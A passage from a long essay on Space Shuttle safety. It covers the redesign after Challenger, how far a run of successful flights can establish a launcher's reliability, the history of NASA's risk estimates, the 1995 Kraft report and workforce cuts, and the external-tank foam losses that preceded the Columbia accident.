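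The commission was harsher, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center. In its view, Thiokol's and Marshall's managers either knew how dangerous the joints were or had no excuse for not knowing.

Testimony from Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, partly supports Vaughan. He told the commission that he too had had a "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", meaning conditions NASA had already encountered. But he warned his managers in writing in July 1985. That October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the seal work with the word "HELP!". Ebeling later told fellow engineers that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted that he had not said so "to the right people". Vaughan's account therefore fits the managers, and most engineers up to early 1985, better than it fits Thiokol's seal specialists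 in the last six months before the launch.

The dates also limit how much anyone can blame on the "operational" label. NASA left the STS-2 erosion out of the top-level review in March 1982, when the Shuttle was officially still in testing and Reagan's speech was four months away. Vaughan adds that because the Shuttle was experimental, parts had problems on every mission, so one more anomaly did not stand out. The right label alone may therefore not have been enough, because people can know that a vehicle is experimental and still stop noticing warning signs.

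Truly's explanation implies that NASA should have been more honest with the public, passengers and customers. If Vaughan is right, that honesty would have changed the launch decisions little, because the engineers' own standard for an acceptable result had shifted. NASA would have needed people outside the project with the authority to reopen decisions that the project considered settled. The record on the joint itself supports Vaughan's explanation more strongly. The "operational" label probably did its damage by giving managers a reason to cut reporting that might have brought in those outsiders.

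### Thirty-two months without a flight

NASA at first hoped to launch again by July 1987, using 72 steel casings it had ordered six months before the accident, with an extra lip to stop the joint from opening. Engineers had suggested that lip as early as 1981. The new design also added a third O-ring. At the commission's urging, NASA accepted oversight by an independent National Research Council panel, which kept asking for more tests.

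Logsdon's list of those tests shows what NASA might have done in the 1970s. Between 1986 and August 1988, engineers fired 18 full-scale joints for short periods, 76 smaller motors and five complete motors. For the last full firing, they made holes in the primary seals with a putty knife and shoelaces so that gas would reach the backups. Most people at NASA who had a view opposed this test because a failure would have halted the launch planned for the following month, but Truly approved it, and the backups held. A Thiokol manager estimated that the redesign had taken four or five times as much work as the original motor.

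NASA re-examined the rest of the Shuttle too. The number of parts graded Criticality 1 rose from 617 to 1,568. Engineers improved the brakes and main engines, and added a pole that would let a crew slide out of a gliding orbiter and parachute down. NASA chose to fly before making other major changes that would take years.

The accident also ended the policy of launching almost everything on the Shuttle. On 15 August 1986 Reagan announced, over NASA's objections, that the agency would stop launching private satellites, with exceptions for reasons such as national security. Eleven of the 24 missions before Challenger's last had carried at least one commercial communications satellite. NASA had already cancelled the Shuttle version of Centaur, a liquid-fuelled upper stage, after spending more than $700 million on it. The Air Force gave up its unopened Shuttle launch site in California and moved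 the satellites meant to launch there to the new expendable Titan IV rocket. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) cites an estimate that the recovery cost the country $12 billion, including the replacement orbiter.

Truly set conditions for the first flight after the accident that resembled those of 1981: a cautious flight plan, a daylight launch and landing, a crew of NASA astronauts only, and the long desert runway at Edwards. But for later flights, NASA published a schedule in October 1986 that rose to between 14 and 16 launches a year, though it had never managed more than nine. A separate National Research Council panel thought four orbiters could sustain 11 to 13 launches a year with significant improvements, and eight to ten without them.

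Discovery took off on 29 September 1988 and landed safely four days later. The Shuttle had now flown 26 times, with 25 successes and one disaster.

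## How many successful flights show that a launcher is reliable

Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle had 24 successes in 24 launches, and NASA's reviewers often treated that record as a reason to accept the same risks again. A short formula gives the highest reliability that a run of successes can prove, and anyone at NASA could have used it on the day Reagan declared the Shuttle operational.

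### The limit for a run without a loss

Suppose that every flight has the same chance, *p*, of destroying the vehicle, and that the result of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of getting through one flight is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long run of successes is unlikely. Statisticians commonly ask how large *p* can be before the run would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. They set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

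*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper limit on the failure chance at 95 percent confidence. When *n* is large, it is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors call this shortcut the "rule of three" and use it for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients.

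| Flights in a row without a loss | Upper limit on the chance of loss per flight | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the orbital flight tests) | 53% | 75% |
| 24 (before Challenger's last flight) | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 87 (between the two accidents) | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The Shuttle's four test flights were too few to rule out a failure rate above one half. Nobody thought it was that dangerous, but that judgment rested on engineering, not on the number of flights. Even showing that the chance of loss was no more than 1 in 100 per flight would have taken 299 flights without an accident, or 33 years at nine flights a year. Showing that it was as low as the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 6,000 years at the 50 flights a year NASA once promised.

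The upper limit can be well above the best estimate, however. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new dye for X-ray patients. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients, and none of the first 167 people to receive the new one had such a reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8 percent, 12 times the old dye's risk, but a doctor who expects the two dyes to be similar has no reason to think the new one is that dangerous. Winkler and colleagues included that expectation in their calculation and got a best estimate of 0.022 percent and a 95 percent upper limit of 0.11 percent.

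Winkler and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which starts from what people already believe and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The starting belief matters a great deal when nothing has yet gone wrong. With only 10 or 20 trials, the starting assumptions that statisticians call neutral give very different answers, so the researchers advise people to state what they know about similar cases.

### The engineers' figure against the managers'

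Suppose an outsider in 1981 thought the engineers' estimate of 1 failure in 100 flights and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 were equally likely to be right. The chance of 24 straight successes was 0.99^24, or 79 percent, if the engineers were right, and 99.98 percent if the managers were. The record was therefore only 1.27 times as likely under the managers' estimate, so the outsider's confidence in that estimate should have risen from 50 percent to only 56 percent. Reaching 95 percent would have taken more than 290 straight successes.

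The loss on flight 25 was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers'. The 24 earlier successes had favored the managers' figure by a factor of 1.27, so all 25 flights together favored the engineers' by about 790 to 1 (1,000 divided by 1.27). Even someone who had started 99 percent sure that the managers were right should now have thought the engineers' figure about eight times as likely as theirs.

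When the two sides disagree this much, a single loss can therefore be far stronger evidence than years of success. The example is artificial because it allows only two estimates of the risk, and the true risk might have been worse than both. The record of earlier rockets would have been a better starting point.

### How people arrived at their estimates

In his appendix to the Challenger commission's report, Richard Feynman estimated the risk of a booster failure from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 24. Many happened on a design's first few flights, so Feynman suggested a failure rate of 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. The Shuttle had two boosters, so its risk of a booster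 failure was double the rate for a single rocket.

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on which records are counted. McDonnell Douglas's earlier review of solid motors, which counted only failures relevant to the Shuttle, gave a rate about one-seventh of Ullian's, but still far higher than 1 in 100,000.

The method of Winkler and colleagues can combine Ullian's evidence with the Shuttle's own record. If each of the two boosters has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, the starting estimate is 1 failure in 25 flights, which can be treated as 25 earlier Shuttle flights with one failure. Adding the 24 successful flights gives one failure in 49, and adding Challenger gives two in 50, or 1 in 25 again. This is a rough calculation, and counting the old record as exactly 25 flights is a matter of judgement. On these assumptions, nearly five years of success only halved the estimated risk, and the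 Challenger accident returned it to its starting value.

NASA officials had objected to such comparisons in a 1985 safety document that Feynman quotes. They argued that Ullian's figures came from rockets without crews, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They preferred engineering judgement to numerical probabilities. They had a point, since NASA inspected the Shuttle more carefully than most rockets, and Feynman agreed that if the risk really were 1 in 100,000, flights alone could never show it. But the working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, which makes the appeal to engineering judgement hard to accept.

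Estimates of the main engines' chance of failure varied just as widely. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300, and NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman made his own estimate of the risk of engine failure, based on the engines' running time. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, mostly on test stands, with perhaps 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, enough for one engine to fly 500 missions, would bring at least one more surprise. That made the risk about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the known faults that engineers had not yet fixed.

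*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists two early studies in which consultants tried to calculate the risk of the whole Shuttle. In 1982 the J. H. Wiggins Company relied on engineering judgement and put the chance of losing a crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. In 1983, three years before the Challenger accident, R. K. Weatherwax of SERA made more use of failure data and put it at about 1 in 35, well above even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

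### Estimates after Challenger

NASA still did not routinely calculate the Shuttle's reliability in the late 1980s, according to *Round Trip to Orbit* (1989), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. It made exceptions for missions that carried nuclear power sources, such as the launch of the Jupiter probe Galileo. One NASA estimate for Galileo put the chance of failure between 1 in 36 and 1 in 168. General Electric calculated a chance of about 1 in 156 that the orbiter would be lost before it released the probe, but it used failure rates that NASA had supplied without explaining them.

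The Office of Technology Assessment based its planning on a reliability of 98 percent, taken from a contractor's range of 97 to 98.6 percent. At 98 percent, the chance of flying 34 times without losing an orbiter is 0.98^34, or about one half. At 11 flights a year, NASA would fly 34 times in just over three years. The chance of losing an orbiter before the first space station assembly flight, then planned as flight 92, was 72 percent.

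The analysts also estimated reliability from the flight record alone, using 50 percent confidence instead of the stricter 95. From 29 flights with one loss, they concluded that the Shuttle was at least 94.3 percent reliable. From the four flights since Challenger, they could conclude only that it was at least 84 percent reliable. NASA had originally specified that each orbiter should have a 97 percent chance of lasting 100 flights, which requires a reliability of 99.97 percent per flight. If NASA had met that specification, the odds against losing an orbiter in the first 25 flights would have been better than 130 to 1.

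These warnings led the office to suggest that Congress consider buying another orbiter and sending more cargo on expendable rockets. NASA was more optimistic, estimating the odds of another loss at between 1 in 80 and 1 in 800, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Building Another Space Shuttle Favored in Congressional Report* (1989).

From the 1990s, NASA made more use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of disaster from the failure chances of parts and the ways they combine. If the failure of either of two parts can destroy the vehicle, analysts roughly add the two chances, and if one part backs up the other, they multiply them. Two seals that each fail once in 100 flights would fail together once in 10,000 flights, but only if no common cause makes both fail. In the booster joint, cold weather and the bending of the steel could disable both O-rings, so multiplying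 would have made the joint look much safer than it was.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Method | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Company | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Weatherwax, SERA | Failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1988 | L-Systems, a NASA contractor | Overall study of Shuttle operations | 1 in 33 to 1 in 71 |
| 1995 | NASA | Risk assessment of ascent and landing, covering some systems | 1 in 131 |
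| 1998 | NASA, unpublished | Similar, without combining the main parts of the vehicle | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | NASA | Full risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA's public risk estimates followed a similar path. The New York Times (2005) reported that officials put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, then lowered the estimate in steps to 1 in 254 by 1998. New assessments in the early 2000s raised it to 1 in 123. Some of the early improvement was real, because NASA had worked hard on the vehicle. But the lowest estimates also came from less complete assessments, and the estimated risk rose when analysts included more of the vehicle.

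### The risk of each flight, in hindsight

Near the end of the programme, NASA used its latest risk model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. Analysts modelled the Shuttle as it was at each stage, using what NASA had since learned, including from both accidents. Benjamin and colleagues report a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight. An earlier news report, relayed in Pearlman's *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (2011), gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16 and 1 in 90 for the last ones.

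If those figures are right, the Shuttle had less than a 10 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, and NASA's managers were reassured by a run of good luck.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk barely changed over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers, and fell substantially only after major events such as the accidents. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that it fell by about 40 percent after Challenger and 35 percent after Columbia.

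The risk also rose at times. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply the external tank's foam insulation, to comply with a government rule. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80 percent. Around the same time, NASA was giving its lowest public estimate of the danger, and successful flights continued for years afterwards.

John Shannon, the Shuttle programme's manager, was partly right when he told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" how high the risk had been. Benjamin and colleagues calculated that even a detailed assessment just before Challenger's last flight would have shown only about a fifth of the true risk, because analysts didn't yet understand how dangerous the booster joints and the foam were. But a fifth of 1 in 10 is 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. NASA therefore had good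 reason to reject that figure, even though it couldn't know the exact risk.

The Shuttle retired in July 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk was constant, this record is consistent with a loss rate between about 1 in 19 and 1 in 560, at 95 percent confidence. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and Weatherwax's of 1 in 35 both fall within that range. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two losses would have been about one in a million.

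The hindsight figures for the early flights look somewhat high compared with the record. They imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but only one occurred. Even if they were correct, there was about a one in four chance of losing no more than one. Analysts who already know how a vehicle failed may also give those failures too much weight. The study is stronger evidence for an early risk of at least several percent than for the exact figures of 1 in 9 or 1 in 12.

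### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that flights are independent and that the chance of failure is constant. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, gives the same conditions for the rule of three. Rockets rarely meet them, because engineers change the design, crews fly heavier cargo, and parts wear out.

New launchers usually become more reliable as they fly. Benjamin and colleagues studied 19 launcher families that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Families with at least five flights failed on 28 percent of their first five launches, while the average over all launches was about 7 percent. In the four cases they examined closely, including the Shuttle, the chance of loss roughly halved every 40 flights. They credit this to a policy of removing each danger as soon as it appeared.

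Their smooth curve does not fit Hamlin's finding that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps. The curve is probably a useful average across several rockets, but it doesn't show what happened on the Shuttle before 1986, when NASA kept flying the same joint even though O-rings repeatedly came back damaged. Flying gives engineers a chance to find faults, but the vehicle gets safer only if they fix them.

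A long record can also make a launcher look riskier than it is. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging* (2011), a study of the Centaur upper stage, found that the average failure rate over the stage's whole history overestimated the risk of its last launches by a factor of more than three. It also traced several failures to design changes meant to improve the stage or fit it to new rockets. Part of the old record no longer applies after a major change, whether or not the change was an improvement.

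Flight conditions matter as much as the design. NASA had 24 successes before Challenger's last launch, but none with the booster joints nearly as cold as they were that morning. If the cold changed the risk, NASA had no relevant flights, so the upper limit on the chance of failure was 100 percent.

### Evidence besides the number of successes

NASA was not going to fly any spacecraft 299 times before relying on it, so it needed other evidence, such as the condition of vehicles that came back. None of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had ended in an accident, but inspectors had found damaged field joints on seven of the 23 flights they could check, which was enough to look for a pattern.

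Near-disasters are informative for the same reason. *NASA Revisits Space Shuttle Close Calls*, a 2005 news article, describes a review of a dozen past missions that had nearly ended in disaster. One had a brake failure and a burst tyre on landing, and another, in 1992, was damaged by orbital debris. Adding those dozen missions to the two accidents gives 14 serious events in 113 flights, or about one in eight. Owen reports in *Shuttle Propulsion System Major Events and the Final 22 Flights* that on another mission, STS-112, only half of the explosive devices meant to release the Shuttle from the launch platform fired. The backups worked, so the flight was recorded as a success.

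Safety margins are another kind of evidence. A bridge designed to hold three times its expected load can cope with heavier traffic or weaker steel than planned. NASA claimed a "safety factor of three" for an O-ring that had burned a third of the way through its radius, because a ring in a laboratory test failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman objected that a bridge would not have a safety factor of three if ordinary traffic cracked a beam a third of the way through. The rings were not supposed to burn at all, so any burning meant engineers did not understand the joint.

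Engineers can rely on a calculation beyond the conditions they have tested only if they understand the physics behind it. In NASA's erosion model, the amount of rubber lost depended on the heat raised to the power 0.58, an exponent the modellers chose because it fitted data from a similar material. Some measurements were double the model's prediction and others were half, and nobody could predict how strong the jet of gas through the putty would be. Feynman saw little wrong with making such a model, but he objected to "believing the answer".

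The main engines show how a standard can slip when engineers only partly explain an anomaly. Under the aviation rule that NASA had adopted, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the approved limit, and a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. NASA moved from testing whole engines to testing parts, then set the limit for one set of blades at 1,375 seconds, the point at which inspectors had first found cracks. In later tests, cracks appeared at 1,150 seconds. Some officials argued that the engines still met the rule because no blade had broken.

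That argument had some support. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades without a blade breaking, so there might have been time to find every crack between flights. Feynman accepted that this might be true, but asked how anyone knew that cracks always grew slowly. Engineers later changed the shape and surface of the blades, and the cracking appeared to stop. This was much better evidence of reliability than another successful flight with the old blades, because the fault itself appeared to be gone.

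Feynman found the best testing practice in the Shuttle's flight software. Programmers checked each new line, then each section, then the whole program. A separate group then tested the program as a suspicious customer would, and NASA treated any error found at that stage as serious and investigated its cause. Testers had found only about six such errors in all. They could search for failures deliberately and as often as they liked, because a failure in a simulator hurts nobody. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because the software had worked so well, but Feynman opposed this.

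Experience with older designs can help too. The largely new Atlas rocket failed ten times in its first 19 flights. Delta's designers started from the existing Thor rocket, which had failed five times in its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Delta failed only once in its first five launches. The Shuttle inherited some technology from earlier rockets, but nobody had previously flown a winged orbiter, large boosters and a fuel tank mounted side by side.

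### How launchers qualify today

Government customers now combine flight records with engineering reviews when they decide whether to trust a commercial rocket. Under NASA's rules for its own uncrewed spacecraft, a rocket can qualify to carry the most valuable payloads by flying successfully 14 times in a row. That record shows 95 percent reliability at 50 percent confidence, but at 95 percent confidence the chance of failure could still be as high as 19 percent. A rocket can also qualify with as few as three flights if NASA examines its design, testing and manufacture more closely.

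The United States Space Force certified the Vulcan rocket for national security launches in March 2025, after two flights. Two successes alone would leave an upper limit of 78 percent on the failure rate, so the case for certification depended almost entirely on engineering evidence. On the second flight, a solid booster lost part of its nozzle, although the rocket still reached its planned orbit. The manufacturer traced the problem to a production defect and test-fired another booster before the Space Force gave its approval.

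Before astronauts flew on SpaceX's Falcon 9, NASA required seven flights of the version that would carry them. It also set a target of at most a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew over a whole mission. Showing that through flights alone would have taken about 800 straight successes, so NASA relied on risk assessments, ground tests and an escape system of a kind the Shuttle never had.

Falcon 9 has since built the kind of record the Shuttle's planners promised. By July 2024 it had flown more than 300 times in a row without losing a payload, enough to put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1 percent. Then an oxygen leak in an upper stage left a batch of satellites in too low an orbit. SpaceX traced the leak to a cracked sensor line, removed the line from later flights and was launching again about two weeks later. The rocket flew about 165 times in 2025, which would have taken the Shuttle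 18 years at nine flights a year.

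## The Shuttle is called mature again, 1988–2003

Between September 1988 and the end of 2002, the Shuttle flew 87 times without an accident. Its crews repaired the Hubble Space Telescope, docked with the Russian station Mir and began building the International Space Station. NASA no longer called the Shuttle operational in the sense that an airliner is, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the agency still planned as if it could have one ready on or near any date it set.

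Outsiders warned against this early on. In 1990 a White House committee under Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, pointed out that the Shuttle had not yet shown it could keep a fixed schedule, and thought the country would probably lose another Shuttle within several years. NASA's managers were more worried about cost. In 1991 they set out to save 3 to 5 percent a year, partly out of a feeling that the agency had overreacted to the Challenger commission and added too many layers of inspection.

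### A shrinking budget

Daniel Goldin, who became head of NASA in April 1992, wanted to move the agency's engineers from the Shuttle to the space station and eventually to Mars. Congress and the White House wouldn't give him more money, so the Shuttle had to become cheaper. The White House's budget request for the Shuttle fell from $4.13 billion for 1993 to $2.98 billion for 1998. Over the decade before the Columbia accident, the programme's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole.

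The space station strained the Shuttle's budget further. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that NASA must cover any overspending on the station from its budget for human spaceflight, and the Shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. In 1997 alone NASA moved $190 million from the Shuttle to the station.

NASA cut the Shuttle's operating costs by 21 percent between 1991 and 1994. The National Academy of Public Administration concluded that the savings came mainly from greater efficiency, with no significant loss of capability, and the consulting firm General Research Corporation called the cuts a "healthy tightening up". In 1994, Goldin called warnings about safety "a bunch of crap". But by early 1995, the Shuttle was still expected to need $2.5 billion more over the next five years than the White House was likely to approve.

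### The Kraft report

In November 1994 Goldin asked Christopher Kraft, a former director of the Johnson Space Center, to find ways of running the Shuttle for much less. Kraft's five colleagues included Frank Borman, a former astronaut who had run Eastern Airlines, and a vice president of General Research Corporation. Others were former executives of Rockwell, which had built the orbiters, and Thiokol, which had built the booster motors. The group knew the Shuttle well, but its task was to cut costs, and some members had worked for the companies whose products they were judging.

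The result was NASA's *Report of the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team* (1995), known as the Kraft report. The team found that the Shuttle had become "a mature and reliable system" and was "about as safe as today's technology will provide".

Its main evidence was the flight record, which included more than 65 successful launches and over a year in space. The team also thought NASA was doing far more work between flights than the vehicle needed. Technicians replaced about 150 pieces of equipment on an orbiter each time, although an average mission produced only ten anomalies, most of them minor. They also retested backup systems that had worked perfectly on the previous flight. Preparing an orbiter took about 750,000 hours of labour, down from a million hours five years earlier. The team believed ground tests were using up most of the hardware's working life.

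Kraft's team argued that some of the safety work did harm. As many as 4,000 people worked on safety, reliability and quality, at a cost of more than $350 million. The team wrote that managers had been hiding behind a "safety shield" since the Challenger accident, afraid to make any decision that involved risk. With so many people checking one another, individuals felt less responsible, which might make the vehicle less safe.

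The Kraft report recommended that NASA freeze the Shuttle's design and make any later changes in batches. With a stable design, technicians could do fewer tests, and NASA might aim to fly an orbiter perhaps five times with very little checking between flights. A single company would take over daily operations and keep a share of any savings. NASA would supervise much less closely, cut its safety staff and consider eventually handing the Shuttle to private owners.

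Parts of this were sensible. Modifications can introduce new faults, as the makers of the Centaur upper stage had found. Kraft's team was especially worried about NASA's plan to make the boosters lighter, and it also had doubts about a lighter external tank made from a new alloy. The team was also right that having 86 contracts with 56 firms made it hard to say who was responsible for the whole vehicle.

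The claim that the Shuttle was mature was much weaker. One loss in about 66 flights is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 7 percent. A rocket can be as safe as technology allows and still kill its crew once in 100 flights, so it may need to be watched as closely as an experimental one. A low anomaly count is reassuring only if engineers understand the anomalies, and most O-ring damage before 1986 had also looked minor.

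Yet the team also complained that the programme was still in a "quasi-development mode", described the main engines as still developmental, and wrote that the Shuttle's challenge was "to progress to operational status". Kraft and his colleagues treated development mainly as a management habit that NASA could give up, but new management could not end it if the vehicle itself still needed development.

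### The critics reply

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who advised NASA, responded in May 1995. In remarks quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the panel wrote that the assumption of maturity "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". It thought the Shuttle might never be mature enough for NASA to freeze its design completely. It also called the talk of a "safety shield" callous, because such talk dismissed people with honest reservations.

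Two months earlier, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had told Goldin in its *Annual Report* (1995) that it had found no safety "show stoppers". The panel was satisfied with how NASA was running the Shuttle, but it objected to the idea that this good record justified less supervision.

José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Bill Clinton on 25 August 1995 that NASA's plans were the biggest threat to crews since the Challenger disaster. Two teams of engineers at Kennedy, one from the government and one from the contractor, had always checked each other's work. Garcia admitted that this was expensive but considered it the most important reason for the Shuttle's success.

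Garcia worked at a center that stood to lose jobs, but his argument should be judged on its merits. Two teams should miss far fewer mistakes than one, but only if their failures are unrelated. The same condition applied to the two O-rings. If the first team relaxes because it knows a second will check its work, as Kraft feared, much of the benefit is lost. Counting the mistakes that only the second team had caught would have been the best way to decide between Garcia and Kraft, but Kraft's team recommended fewer checks without giving such a count.

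### One contractor and a smaller workforce

NASA took Kraft's advice. Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, the two main operations contractors, formed a joint company called United Space Alliance. NASA chose the company without a competition in November 1995 and signed the contract with it on 1 October 1996. The company took over most of the work of preparing orbiters, training crews and planning missions, including many inspections that NASA staff had done. NASA still decided whether to launch and kept overall responsibility for safety, but it relied more on audits of the contractor's work.

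The contract was meant to reward savings without endangering crews. United Space Alliance kept 35 percent of any money it saved and NASA kept the rest, but the company had to meet a series of safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee. Supporters predicted savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s. By one estimate, the contract saved a total of a little over $1 billion in its first six years. Savings fell short partly because the Marshall center successfully resisted handing over its contracts for the engines, boosters and external tank.

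Goldin also moved control of the programme from Washington back to the Johnson Space Center, where it had been before the Challenger accident. Bryan O'Connor, the former astronaut who had doubted the four-flight test programme in 1982, by then ran the Shuttle programme at headquarters. He argued that NASA was returning to a structure that had already failed, and resigned when Goldin went ahead.

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 | 2002 |
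|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA staff | 3,781 | 2,959 | 2,195 | 1,718 |
| of whom at Kennedy | 1,373 | 1,018 | 788 | 615 |
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 22,387 | 17,281 | 15,744 |
| Total | 30,091 | 25,346 | 19,476 | 17,462 |

The total workforce fell by 42 percent and NASA's own part of it by 55 percent, so the people who could check the contractor's work left faster than the people doing it. The director of the Kennedy Space Center threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his staff, particularly the safety staff.

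The strongest defence of these changes came from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had attacked the Kraft report. Its *Review of Issues Associated with Safe Operation and Management* (November 1996) concluded that streamlining had not created "unacceptable flight or ground risks". The panel found the new contract workable and thought the managers knew and trusted one another. The 1996 review deserves more weight than the favourable reviews of 1994, which came before the contract and the deepest cuts.

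But the panel based much of its confidence on the people then in charge, and expected the real test to come when they left. It worried that contractors' employees would lose the NASA colleagues they could go to with concerns they did not want to raise with their own bosses. It also wanted NASA to have the final say on which anomalies were "in-family", meaning engineers had seen them before and believed they understood them.

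### Surprises from a mature vehicle

In July 1999, five seconds after Columbia lifted off on STS-93, a short circuit cut power to two of the six computers that controlled its main engines. The backups worked and the crew reached orbit. Engineers traced the fault to a damaged wire, and NASA had Columbia's wiring inspected thoroughly for the first time. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003), inspectors found 4,884 anomalies in a vehicle that had been flying for 18 years.

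Most of the damage was in places where technicians often worked, which partly supports Kraft's complaint that unnecessary handling wore the Shuttle out. But later inspections of Discovery also found damage where people rarely went. Cutting back on inspections would have reduced handling but left much of this damage undiscovered.

After STS-93, Goldin asked Harry McDonald, the director of another NASA center, to lead a team of outside and NASA experts in reviewing the Shuttle. NASA's *Shuttle Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) praised the workforce's skill and dedication but warned of "success-engendered safety optimism". The team also found that in some important technical areas NASA depended on a single person. It concluded that the Shuttle could not be considered operational in the usual sense, because it would always need a lot of skilled manual work.

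NASA's leaders accepted much of this. They stopped cutting staff in 2000 and began to hire several hundred people. They had already dropped the idea of freezing the design, only a year after adopting it. But money for upgrades, which had fallen from $455 million in 1994 to $175 million in 1999, recovered slowly and was still only $380 million in 2002.

### A deadline for the space station

By 2001 the space station was $4 billion over its projected budget. President George W. Bush's new administration limited it to a smaller design and said it would consider a larger one only if NASA showed it could control costs and keep to its plans. The last American part of the smaller design was Node 2, a module to which Europe and Japan would attach their laboratories. NASA scheduled its launch for 19 February 2004. Bush then appointed Sean O'Keefe, the White House budget official who had presented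 the plan to Congress, to run NASA.

The date was realistic when planners chose it. But station missions had to fly in a fixed order, so a delay to one could push back all the later ones. In the summer of 2002, technical problems grounded the whole fleet, and NASA soon needed to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. It reduced some tests, planned for technicians to work through the winter holidays and arranged to hire a third shift. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch of Node 2.

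In December 2002 the Shuttle and station managers told O'Keefe that the launch would probably take place between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but the official target stayed the same.

Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there had been no undue pressure, but many employees said there had been. The board believed the employees, and the managers' own briefings support the employees' account. Typically, more than half the slides O'Keefe saw each month were about how many spare days remained before the Node 2 deadline. The deadline did not force anyone to ignore a known danger, but it made any problem that might ground the fleet very hard to acknowledge.

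### Foam from the external tank

The external tank held liquid oxygen at −297 °F and liquid hydrogen at −423 °F. Without insulation, thick ice would have formed on the outside and could have broken off and hit the orbiter during launch. The manufacturer covered most of the tank with an inch or two of sprayed foam. Workers shaped thicker pieces by hand, including two wedges called bipod ramps, which covered the fittings that held the orbiter's nose to the tank.

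The Shuttle's designers required that the tank shed no foam or other debris from areas where it might hit the orbiter, apart from material worn away by normal heating. They required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a nickel dropped from 17 centimetres.

No mission met the debris requirements. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs exist, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 marks in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, which lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable photographs, or about one in ten. NASA had missed two of those seven until the board asked it to recheck its photographs.

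| Flight | Damage | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | Left ramp lost a piece 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles; did not address the cause |
| STS-27, December 1988 | Debris from a booster's nose cap; 707 marks, one tile gone | Changed the nose-cap material |
| STS-32, January 1990 | Foam lost near and from the left ramp; 111 marks underneath | Made vent holes in the foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | Left ramp lost a piece 26 by 10 inches; largest area of tile damage so far | "Accepted flight risk" |
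| STS-87, November 1997 | Foam lost elsewhere on the tank; 308 marks | Thinned and vented the foam over nine flights |
| STS-112, October 2002 | Left ramp lost a piece 12 inches long, which hit a booster | Asked for a study, due after the next launch |

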